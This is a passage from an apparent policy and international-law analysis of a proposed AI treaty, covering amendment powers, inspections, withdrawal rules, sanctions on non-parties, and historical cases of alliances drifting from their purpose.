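The *Wimbledon* reply is a good answer to the general complaint that treaties tie a state's hands. However, the rule about the canal was in the text that Germany had signed, and nobody could rewrite it without a new agreement. Under the MIRI draft, officials can change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that members must declare, and the boundaries of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues suggest that the cluster limit might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, and that the research rules might one day extend beyond machine learning to other approaches, such as systems modelled on the brain. The United States and China can each veto such changes, so the *Wimbledon* reply works for them. The other members consent in advance to whatever changes those two governments later accept.

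Earlier treaties limited this kind of advance consent in different ways. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already lists. The new limit binds all parties, including those that voted against it. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The International Whaling Commission changes its rules by a three-quarters majority but exempts any member that objects in time. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales lawfully.

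The whaling rule protects self-government well, but it exempted one of the countries the ban was meant to stop, and an AI treaty could hardly survive a similar exemption. The Montreal division would suit an AI treaty better. The council could move the training threshold within a range fixed in the treaty, such as 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, while a new category of forbidden research would need each member's ratification. Waiting for ratification would slow the response to a sudden discovery, so the thirty-day emergency power in the MIRI draft might have to last longer.

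Members would also need domestic laws that let their regulators carry out the council's decisions. In 2006 an American appeals court held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States ratified it were political commitments, which American courts could not enforce. The judges doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. If a court ruled the same way on a council decision to lower the training threshold, American companies could ignore the new threshold until Congress acted.

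### Inspectors in laboratories

A commentary by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World argues that inspecting AI would require a degree of digital surveillance that no major power would accept. It adds that even a treaty confined to military AI would affect civilian technology, since the same model can serve both purposes. Inspectors at a data centre can do much of their work with meters and cameras, and can keep many secrets out of their reports. Research is harder to inspect because the evidence is often in people's heads.

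The MIRI draft divides restricted research into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which they must forbid and may not support through funding, publication or teaching. Under Article IX, which covers verification, each member creates an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials may interview people who used to do restricted research or now do closely related work. The coalition may also track where these people are employed, and the United States and China may place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

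So Chinese officials could question a mathematician in Paris about her ideas, while French officials would have no matching right in Beijing. A lecturer who explained a more efficient way to train models might be committing a crime. American courts have never settled whether the government may forbid people to discuss ideas they developed themselves. The government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court.

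Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions can be narrow, and that governments already do comparable things. The American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial power station, and IAEA inspectors may interview plant operators. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, which also let other governments know where the scientists were. The number of people may also be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would take about 20 interviews each working day. If the coalition extended the list to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, it would need to do 280 a day.

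They also argue that the race threatens freedom more than the treaty does, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. A government may find this convincing if it thinks superintelligence is near, but if it doubts that, it would see little benefit in accepting the surveillance.

The draft lets a researcher's own government oversee her interview, which protects her from bullying or recruitment as a spy but also makes her less likely to admit that her government is cheating. In 2002 the Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to question scientists without Iraqi officials present, but many scientists refused to talk unless an official sat in or a tape recorder was running.

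This objection seems weak against inspecting declared data centres but strong against interviews run by two rival powers. Staff of the technical body could conduct the interviews instead, and each government could be entitled to the same protections. Members could also start with controls on research funding and publication, as Scher and colleagues suggest doing domestically. These steps would reassure researchers but might miss a small group that worked in secret and published nothing.

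If drafters ignore sovereignty objections, governments may write their own exceptions into domestic law after they join. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the Convention contains no such exception. If an AI treaty left room for similar laws, its members could opt out of inspections one by one.

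### Unequal members

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had tested them before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and built its own bomb. More than fifty years later, the five still have their weapons, and many of the other members think the five have not kept their promise on disarmament.

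The MIRI draft treats states more equally in one respect, because its training limits also apply to the United States and China. But it concentrates power more, because those two countries run the council, receive all the coalition's information and approve medium-sized training runs anywhere in the world. They would also gain most from the lighter inspections at sensitive sites, since the largest military powers have the most such sites. Scher and colleagues admit that members might see this as unfair.

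Suppose an Indian laboratory wanted to adapt a freely available model of 100 billion weights to Hindi and other Indian languages, using 100 billion tokens of text. At six operations for each weight and token, the run would take:

6 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is below the post-training limit of 10^23, so the treaty would allow the run in principle. But it is above the Monitored Threshold, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit the laboratory and approve the run in writing. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020, and an Indian government would find it hard to explain why China had a veto over a Hindi language model.

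The limits also preserve existing advantages. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the Strict Threshold by mid-2025. A country without one would have to rent or adapt someone else's. TRT World warns that a state dependent on foreign models and data centres cannot fully enforce its own standards.

Developing countries have talked more about access to AI than about limiting it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, particularly in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 countries, on building AI capacity in developing countries. That September a UN advisory body reported that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to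 none of seven prominent international efforts to govern AI. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, has published a proposal for a world AI organisation that would help transfer technology as well as monitor safety standards.

The MIRI draft would give these countries access to chips and existing models, and let them train specialised systems for purposes such as medicine and climate research. But Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure only as a possible incentive for states to join, and no article specifies how much computing a poor country would get. A drafter could make access a right by guaranteeing a share of the members' computing clusters, and could let states outside the council choose who holds a few of its seats.

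Some inequality would remain, since only a few countries can build superintelligence or cut off the chips it needs. A smaller state might accept this inequality in exchange for protection from a danger it could not stop alone, as most non-nuclear states accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it restrained their neighbours. It would have much less reason to accept a Chinese or American veto over its language models. Approval by the technical body would serve the same safety purpose and offend fewer governments.

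### States that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. Under Article 35, a treaty obligation binds a non-party only if that state accepts it expressly and in writing. The MIRI draft nevertheless aims to stop work on superintelligence everywhere, and denies AI chips to non-parties in the name of "all life on Earth". A government outside the treaty could fairly object that other states had made a law for it and were punishing it for disobeying.

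Whether the law protects that government depends on what the members do to it:

| Measure against a non-party | Legal basis | Must the target have broken an obligation first? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or rent out computing power | Freedom to choose trading partners, subject to trade treaties | No |
| Freezing state assets or suspending an aviation treaty | Countermeasure | Yes |
| Hacking a data centre without using force | Countermeasure | Yes |
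| Military attack | Self-defence or a Security Council resolution | A breach alone is not enough |

Retorsion is the legal term for an unfriendly but lawful act, such as a refusal to trade. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice did not find that the United States' near-total halt in trade with Nicaragua violated the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. If a member has agreed with a non-party not to restrict trade, however, it would have to rely on that agreement's national security exception. A country that no supplier will serve has little freedom left in practice, but the law generally allows each supplier to refuse.

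Countermeasures have to meet stricter conditions, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. The target must have broken an obligation to the responding state. The responding state must first call on the target to stop and, except in urgent cases, offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. A state that hasn't joined the AI treaty doesn't break any obligation under it by training a huge model, so the treaty alone cannot justify freezing that state's reserves or hacking its computers.

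General international law might supply the missing obligation. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, published in the online journal Just Security, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the warnings from the heads of technology companies demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Another Just Security article says governments already have rules and accountability mechanisms that do not depend on the technology. A third explains that lawyers can interpret general rules to cover new developments, as the International Court of Justice did when it applied the law on force to every kind of weapon.

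The most relevant general rule is a duty of care towards other states. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible in 1949, because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The judges said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, the Court found that all states have a duty under customary law to take care to prevent significant environmental harm, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. It added that a state outside the treaties may meet this duty by cooperating as fully as a member, but otherwise must show by other means that it is taking enough care.

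By analogy, a government might breach its duty of care if it let a company train a model despite good reason to think the model could escape and cause havoc abroad. A widely accepted AI treaty would help to show what reasonable care involved, even if it did not bind that government directly. Such a breach could make some countermeasures lawful, but the argument has gaps. The climate opinion concerned harm that scientists had measured for decades, whereas experts still disagree about whether a particular training run is dangerous. Lawyers also dispute whether states that have not been injured themselves may take countermeasures, although many governments froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022 without having been attacked.

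The sovereignty objection does not rule out an embargo on chips. It is much stronger against seizures and sabotage, unless the members can prove that a non-party has broken a rule that binds it. Drafters could make the embargo fairer by following the Montreal Protocol and exempting any non-party that lets inspectors confirm it is keeping to the limits.

### The American and Chinese positions

American officials object mainly to international authority over AI. TRT World reports that the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration that 58 countries endorsed in Paris. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and had let Chinese companies influence technical standards. Kratsios made the same objection at the Security Council, and Trump repeated it in Shenzhen in November 2026, even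 though his government now talks to Beijing about AI incidents.

China supports an international institution but wants it to respect national sovereignty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt AI supply chains, an evident reference to American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to TRT World, the plan is based on equal access, closer collaboration and fewer restrictions on hardware and the movement of talent.

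Parts of the MIRI draft are compatible with these positions. Its council cannot overrule the United States, which meets part of the American complaint, and the draft would let China buy chips that American rules now deny it. But neither government has offered to limit training, and an institution that spread AI hardware more widely would make such a limit harder to enforce. The hotline planned at their September summit would require much less of either side. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, suggests that emergency safeguards of this kind may be the minimum that countries with such different approaches can agree on.

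### How much notice a departing state should give

A government is more likely to accept limits on its freedom if it can leave the agreement, but the easier it is to leave, the less the other members can rely on its promise. Under the Vienna Convention, a member of a treaty without an exit clause can usually leave only if all the other members agree. Article 56 makes exceptions where the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this might apply if a non-party gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But Scher and colleagues already list states outside the agreement among the main threats to it, so members could hardly claim they had not foreseen such a threat. An AI treaty therefore needs to state the conditions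 for leaving.

Article XV of the MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to remove or disable its AI chips. Scher and colleagues fear that a state might join to build up its computing power and then leave with it. The notice period gives inspectors time to supervise the removal, and gives everyone else time to respond if the state stops cooperating. After leaving, the state would still be subject to sanctions and Protective Actions, because those also apply to non-parties.

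Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. He considers a member that has complied with the treaty and discovers that an outsider is building a data centre large enough to reach the treaty's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, though the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. If the member gives four months' notice when construction starts, it can resume training at about the time the outsider can begin. That notice period is fairly short for a treaty. Finke puts it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied, so roughly seven in ten required longer notice.

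Each rule works badly in the case the other was designed for. With 12 months' notice, the outsider in Finke's example could train for eight months before the departing member was free to start. A site with 100,000 H100s could match the largest runs of 2025 in about five of those months, and the departing member would have no large clusters to catch up with. With four months' notice and no surrender of chips, a cheat with a million H100-equivalents could leave lawfully and reach the same scale two weeks later. The other members would have about four and a half months in total to stop it.

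The choice depends on whether the members can restrain outsiders. Scher and colleagues expect members to stop a foreign project together, so no member would need to leave and join the race. Finke assumes that members may have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth. If Finke is right, a state that fears being overtaken will not wait 12 months to leave, even if it has agreed to.

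Cheating by another member is a weaker reason for a short notice period. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party suspend its obligations after a serious breach that radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. If China cheated, the United States could respond without leaving, though it would first have to notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, give them three months to object. Drafters could write a faster suspension procedure into the treaty. They could also keep 12 months as the normal notice period for leaving but shorten it to four months once the technical body confirmed that an outsider was building a site above an agreed size.

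A rule that departing members must surrender their chips would also be hard to enforce. A government that has decided to leave has little reason to disable machines worth billions of dollars, and nobody could remove America's data centres against its will. The two leading powers could probably ignore a rule that small members would have to take seriously. A narrower rule could follow Resolution 1887 of 2009, in which the Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve a right to take back material and equipment if the buyer ended its agreement on inspections. A similar term for chips that members sold one another under the treaty would look less like confiscation, and the seller could enforce it with a digital licence that expired when the buyer left.

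### North Korea's departure

A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and tell them what those events are. North Korea joined in 1985. By early 1993, inspectors suspected that it had produced more plutonium than it declared. When the IAEA asked to examine two more sites, North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave, citing American military exercises and the agency's alleged bias. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year, it agreed to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new power stations.

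The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Many governments rejected this reasoning, and the treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea left lawfully. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Security Council took no action at the time, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

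An AI treaty could easily close the loophole by requiring a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period. It could also make departing states answer for earlier breaches and let inspectors stay until the notice expires. But longer notice would probably not have stopped North Korea. The other states had more than three years between the withdrawal and the test, and they could not agree on a response that North Korea's leaders feared enough to stop.

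The United States gave the required six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and nobody penalised it for either decision. Other governments will remember this when they judge how long an American promise on AI would last.

### A date for reviewing the limits

States would have less need to leave if the treaty relaxed its limits as AI became safer. The MIRI draft is meant to last, perhaps for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues mention possible conditions for ending it, including expert agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work, and a research field that has been solving such problems for years. Under the consensus rule, though, either leading power could keep the limits in place after most members thought the danger had passed.

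Finke proposes a fixed term instead. Members would create a new organisation at the start, and it would set the conditions for safe development when the term ended. The training limit could then rise in steps as developers met those conditions. The organisation would wait because a condition written today would probably be either too vague to verify or too crude to track the real danger. Companies would also spend years working out how to satisfy its wording without making their models safer. A panel of experts could judge the danger more flexibly, but governments might disagree with the panel about how much risk to accept, or whether to count unemployment as well as extinction.

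Fixed terms also have drawbacks. Developers who expected the limits to lapse would stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the day after, and interested parties would lobby governments as the date approached. Drafters can reduce the incentive to prepare by keeping the old limits in force until the new organisation has set its conditions. This would also stop one government from ending the restrictions by blocking a decision.

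An expiry date can give weaker members something to bargain with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years. When that term ended in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for new promises on disarmament and a nuclear test ban. The test ban has still not come into force, and those states can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

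## Keeping an alliance to the purpose it was formed for

A treaty with no expiry date sets no deadline for its members to reconsider its purpose. An AI coalition would keep a register of the world's large computing clusters, control the sale of new chips, and question researchers about their work. Its founders would want these powers to prevent superintelligence, but their successors might use them to weaken a trade rival or watch political opponents.

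Coalition drift occurs when an alliance formed for one purpose comes to use its powers for others without the consent of the members whose money, territory and people it uses. If those members openly accepted the new purpose and could have refused it, the change is better called adaptation. A legal change can still be drift if the alliance's rules let a few members decide for the rest.

### Why alliances drift

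Alliances tend to follow their strongest member because the others depend on its ships, intelligence or money. A smaller member that dislikes a new use of the alliance has to weigh its objection against the risk of losing that support.

Officials also have reasons to keep an institution going after it has done its job. Their careers and budgets depend on the institution, and they often sincerely believe that their skills could solve a related problem.

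Vague wording makes both kinds of pressure harder to resist. Negotiators often choose a vague term because they cannot agree on a precise one. Each government then signs with its own interpretation in mind, and the first to act turns its interpretation into practice.

Finally, once a tool exists, using it for another purpose is cheap. Suppose a worldwide chip register costs 100 to build, and a government would gain 20 by using it to spy on foreign companies. The government would not build the register just to spy. But once countries have built one under a treaty, an extra search might cost only 1, which makes spying worthwhile.

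### The Delian League

In 478 BC Athens and other Greek cities, many of them on Aegean islands, formed an alliance to continue their war against Persia. Historians call it the Delian League because it kept its treasury on the island of Delos. Members supplied either warships or an annual payment, and each apparently had an equal vote.

According to the Athenian historian Thucydides, most allies came to prefer paying money to supplying ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet, so an ally that later rebelled had few ships and little experience of war. When Naxos tried to leave, in about 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos rebelled in 465 after quarrelling with Athens over trading posts and a mine, a dispute unrelated to Persia. Athens won after a long siege, took the mine and made the Thasians pull down their walls.

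By 454 Athens had moved the treasury to its own city, and it kept collecting payments after the fighting with Persia stopped. Some of the money probably helped pay for the Parthenon. Plutarch, writing some five centuries later, reports that Athenian critics called this an insult to the allies. Pericles, the leading politician in Athens, supposedly replied that the city owed the allies no account of the money as long as it kept the Persians away.

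Equal votes gave the allies little protection. In Thucydides' account, envoys from Mytilene, which rebelled in 428 BC, say the allies were too numerous to unite against Athens. They also complain that they had joined to free the Greeks from Persia, not to help Athens enslave them. The empire provoked repeated revolts. Thucydides thought the real cause of the Peloponnesian War was Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Athens lost that war in 404, along with its empire and its fleet.

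Athens founded a second league a generation later, this time against Sparta, and put its promises in writing. It would collect no tribute, send no garrisons or governors, and let no Athenian own land in allied territory. The allies also got a council of their own. These promises helped attract dozens of cities. But Athens later collected "contributions" instead of tribute and stationed troops in some cities. In 357 BC several of the strongest allies rebelled and won their independence within two years.

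### Inspections and sanctions in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it experts, aircraft and intelligence. Iraq hid documents and equipment, so the inspectors began intercepting the radio traffic of the units they suspected of hiding them. The United States had the best equipment and the most analysts for this work.

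In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also used UNSCOM's monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling the commission's leaders. American officials answered that their help had served the inspections. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said that the United States and other governments had sought information unrelated to weapons, such as Saddam Hussein's movements.

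Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, partly as an excuse to obstruct them, and now it had some evidence. The bombing campaign of December 1998 made the suspicion worse. William Arkin, a military analyst, counted 13 of its 100 targets as connected with forbidden weapons or missiles, and 49 as connected with the government's own security and control. Russia, China and France criticised UNSCOM, which never returned to Iraq. The inspectors who replaced it were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Their head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments should give intelligence to the inspectors but receive none from them.

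The purpose of the sanctions changed more openly. The Security Council imposed them in 1990 to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The following year it promised to end the ban on Iraqi oil exports once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But President George H. W. Bush said within weeks that he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that disarmament alone should end them, and a 1998 law made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Because the sanctions had no expiry date, the United States could keep them in place by refusing to agree that Iraq had complied.

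A government has reason to comply only if it expects to be better off. If compliance costs it C, relief from sanctions is worth R, and it believes relief will follow with probability r, it should comply when:

r × R > C

If relief is worth 10 to the government and giving up the weapons is a loss of 4, complying is worthwhile only if the chance of relief, r, is above 40 percent. If the government also expects the inspectors' information to help an enemy attack it, a further loss of 3, r must be above 70 percent. American policy lowered r, and the eavesdropping raised C, the total loss the government expected from complying.

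France and Russia wanted the sanctions eased. Denis Halliday, who ran the UN's humanitarian programme in Iraq, resigned in 1998 in protest at the suffering they caused. Defenders of the policy reply that Saddam obstructed inspectors from the beginning, and that the sanctions kept him from rebuilding his army. Both claims are true, but the result was still poor, because the Security Council had largely got the disarmament it wanted but had lost the means of confirming it. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

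### The 2011 Libya mandate

In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. Air strikes soon stopped the advance. A month later the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations as long as he was in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels, who captured and killed Gaddafi in October after NATO aircraft hit his convoy.

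Supporters argued that no civilian was safe while Gaddafi commanded an army. The resolution's wording was broad enough to make this a respectable legal position. Russia and China thought the coalition had gone beyond its mandate, as did South Africa, which had voted for the resolution. The African Union had tried to arrange a ceasefire and complained that the coalition ignored it. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the intervention had drifted from protecting civilians into regime change.

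In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria. The Russian ambassador cited Libya as a reason, although Russia also had an ally in Damascus to protect. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and North Korean officials said in 2011 that the bargain had been a trick to disarm him before attacking. A government asked to surrender its AI chips could reason the same way.

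### NATO after 1991

NATO lost its main opponent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 with UN authority. It then bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without UN authority, and took command of an international force in Afghanistan in 2003. Its membership grew from 16 states to 32.

All four pressures affected NATO. The United States led most of the new operations, officials looked for new tasks, and members interpreted an old text broadly. The political scientist Celeste Wallander argued that NATO survived because many of its assets, such as joint planning and shared command, were useful for more than deterring the Soviet army.

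Yet many people regard the result as a legitimate adaptation. Any member could have blocked a new operation, every member ratified each enlargement, and the new members had asked to join. When a German opposition party complained that the government had accepted NATO's 1999 strategy without parliament's approval, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the strategy developed the treaty without amending it.

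Russia objected strongly to NATO's enlargement and to the war over Kosovo. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1997 that enlargement would turn Russia against the West. Supporters of enlargement reply that Russia has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine, neither of which belonged to NATO, and that the alliance was available for its original task when Europe needed it again. People who disagree about Russia's motives will disagree about how much harm enlargement did. The members' consent also did not cover Yugoslavia, which had no vote on whether NATO should bomb it.

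NATO survived its change of purpose better than the Delian League did because NATO's members kept their own armies and vetoes. This comparison raises a problem for the MIRI draft, which gives a veto to only two members and asks the rest to put their chips under the coalition's control.

### Other uses for an AI coalition's tools

Most of the powers that Scher and colleagues propose have an obvious second use:

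| Power in the MIRI draft | Intended use | Possible later use |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and 14 days' notice of every transfer | Finding illegal clusters | Learning where a competitor plans to expand |
| Access to the code and data for training runs in the monitored band | Checking that developers use approved methods | Copying a foreign company's methods |
| Control over sales of chipmaking equipment | Preventing a member from building up chip production and leaving | Protecting existing chipmakers from competition |
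| Limits on yearly production of AI chips | Preventing stockpiles | Keeping chips scarce for other countries |
| Interviews with researchers and records of their employment | Detecting forbidden research | Recruiting scientists or tracking dissidents |

Governments already use chip controls for more than one purpose. The United States restricted sales to China on national security grounds, but in August 2025 it agreed to let NVIDIA and AMD sell some of the restricted chips there in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

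The draft's information rules would make commercial spying easy. Developers have to give the technical body intermediate copies of their models when it asks, and Article X forbids the body to filter what it passes to the United States and China. But Article XIII denies parties access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft should state which article prevails. Otherwise, a Korean company would have to trust the governments of its American and Chinese competitors to interpret the text in its favor.

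The rule against filtering also conflicts with the technical body's duty to protect whistleblowers' identities, because it contains no exception for names. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre, her name might go straight to the government she had accused. She could report anonymously, but investigators would then find it harder to question her or offer her asylum.

The two leading powers could also gain a lasting monopoly more gradually. Under Article IV, the technical body may allow training runs above the Strict Threshold for medicine, self-driving cars, safety tests and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". The United States and China can each veto an exemption. If they approved each other's requests and vetoed everyone else's, their companies could keep training large models while the treaty barred the rest of the world from doing so.

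### Openings in the text

Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the agreement when all its members consent. The council must send a proposed amendment to the other parties and explain its expected effects. Those parties may suggest changes, but they don't vote on the amendment or ratify it. The council initially has only two members, the United States and China, so they could amend the ban on superintelligence to allow their own joint project. Another party, such as France, would be bound by that amendment and could not refuse it. It could leave the agreement, but only by giving up its large chip clusters.

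The council could also change a lot without an amendment. The technical body may widen the definition of dangerous AI activities and move the boundaries of restricted research unless a council member objects. The draft's definition of AI is already broad, and Scher and colleagues concede that it may need narrowing to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

Definitions matter so much because the use of force depends on them. Suppose the Director-General lowers the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A developer who goes ahead with an unapproved run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would then exceed the limit, which is enough to expose the project to a Protective Action. Such an emergency change lasts 30 days, but the text does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing it when it expires, although either council member could stop her.

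The council would also be a weak check on its members, since either could veto a finding that it had misused its own powers.

### Safeguards in the text

The strongest safeguard is the ban on using Protective Actions as a pretext for other aims, such as changing a government. It would have forbidden what the coalition did in Libya, or at least forced its leaders to argue harder to justify it. But the ban applies only to Protective Actions, not to the export rules, the chip register or the interviews, where a change of purpose would be easier and less visible. The council could also keep sanctions in place until a government fell, as the United States tried to do with Iraq.

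The draft also leaves temporary occupation open, because it prohibits only permanent occupation. A drafter could close this gap by copying the wording of the Libya resolution, which excluded a foreign occupation force "of any form".

Under the stopping conditions, an action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. If certification is a council decision, an attacker that sits on the council can prolong the action by withholding its consent. An action must also end when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, but the draft adds that this may include "sufficient safeguards to prevent restricted research activities". Inspectors can count chips but cannot show that nobody in a country is working on a better algorithm. An attacker might claim that only a new government could provide sufficient safeguards, much as NATO's leaders claimed that civilians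 would not be safe under Gaddafi. It would be safer to end the action once inspectors control the chips and to deal with research through ordinary monitoring.

All parties may attend a review conference every three years, where they can complain in public and compare experiences, but the conference cannot change rules or overturn decisions. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022, the parties failed to agree on a final document. The conference would be more useful if it could reject an exemption or end a sanction by a two-thirds vote.

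### The reply that a race concentrates power more

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a race would concentrate power more, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. They say a halt would give societies time to decide who should govern the technology, and that narrow powers, shared control and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

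The comparison is persuasive if the only alternatives are this treaty and an unrestricted race, because control over existing models and chips is a much smaller power than control over superintelligence. But a drafter can also compare versions of the treaty, and the danger of a race doesn't justify a version that lets the council amend the agreement alone or sends every member's secrets to Washington and Beijing.

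The reply is also less convincing about the end of the halt than about its beginning. Scher and colleagues suggest that the world might need a globally monitored project to develop AI before the restrictions end, and that governments might also have to solve problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. These are sensible aims, but the council would decide when they had been met. Its members could keep adding conditions, as the United States did with Iraq, or put themselves in charge of the project. Drafters should therefore decide who may run the project at the start, while the United States and China still need other countries to join.

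### Additional safeguards

An AI treaty could limit what its members may use it to justify, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The convention forbids members to use it as grounds for measures it does not provide for, or to maintain restrictions on peaceful trade in chemicals that conflict with their obligations under it. An AI treaty could also require governments to use inspection data only to judge compliance. A member harmed by misuse of the treaty could then point to a specific breach. These clauses won't stop a determined government, and some members of the chemical treaty have long complained that others still restrict exports to them.

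**Particular measures can have expiry dates.** If a sanction or production limit lapses after 12 months unless the council renews it, a single member can no longer keep it in force by vetoing its removal. The UN Security Council did this in 2000, when it limited its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to a year. But an ally of the violator on the council can veto the renewal. Drafters could limit that risk by having measures continue automatically if inspectors report that the breach is ongoing.

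**Independent review.** The Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations under sanctions for links to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. After European judges objected that those listed had no fair way to challenge their listing, the council created the post of ombudsperson in 2009 to examine their cases. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously disagrees or a member refers the case to the full council. The permanent members accepted a rule that normally favours the applicant. An AI treaty could give a similar reviewer power over refused chip sales, forbidden research and exemptions, but the great powers would find it much harder to accept review of their own conduct.

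**Limits on sharing inspection data.** The United States and China want raw information about each other because neither trusts the technical body to judge the other, but that doesn't justify giving them raw information about Brazil. The technical body could keep other members' data to itself and share only its conclusions, unless it found signs of a violation. Scher and colleagues mention a practice among intelligence agencies that requires the recipient of a secret to get the originator's permission before passing it on. Under stricter limits, members would rely more on the technical body's staff, so they would need to audit the staff and rotate those with access.

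The version of the treaty published by If Anyone Builds It spreads power much more widely. All parties meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy and elect 10 of the 15 council members. Any party can veto an amendment, which would make it very hard to change the treaty's purpose but also hard to fix its mistakes. If 100 parties decided independently and each had a 99 percent chance of accepting a useful amendment, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 37 percent.

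Ordinary council decisions are easier to pass, perhaps too easy. If only the quorum of ten members attended and a majority of those present were enough, six votes could widen the limits on research. The five permanent members of the Security Council would then need just one ally. Giving each member one vote also does not help much when many members depend on the strongest, as the Delian League shows. A better rule for changes of purpose might require the consent of the whole council, two thirds of all parties, and a majority of the parties that make neither frontier models nor advanced chips.

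### How a leading state could show restraint

These safeguards limit what the coalition does, but a leading state could still leave it, or use AI it already has, to dominate the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI gave it the means. The paper aims to help avert a preventive war, in which a rival attacks early because it fears being helpless later.

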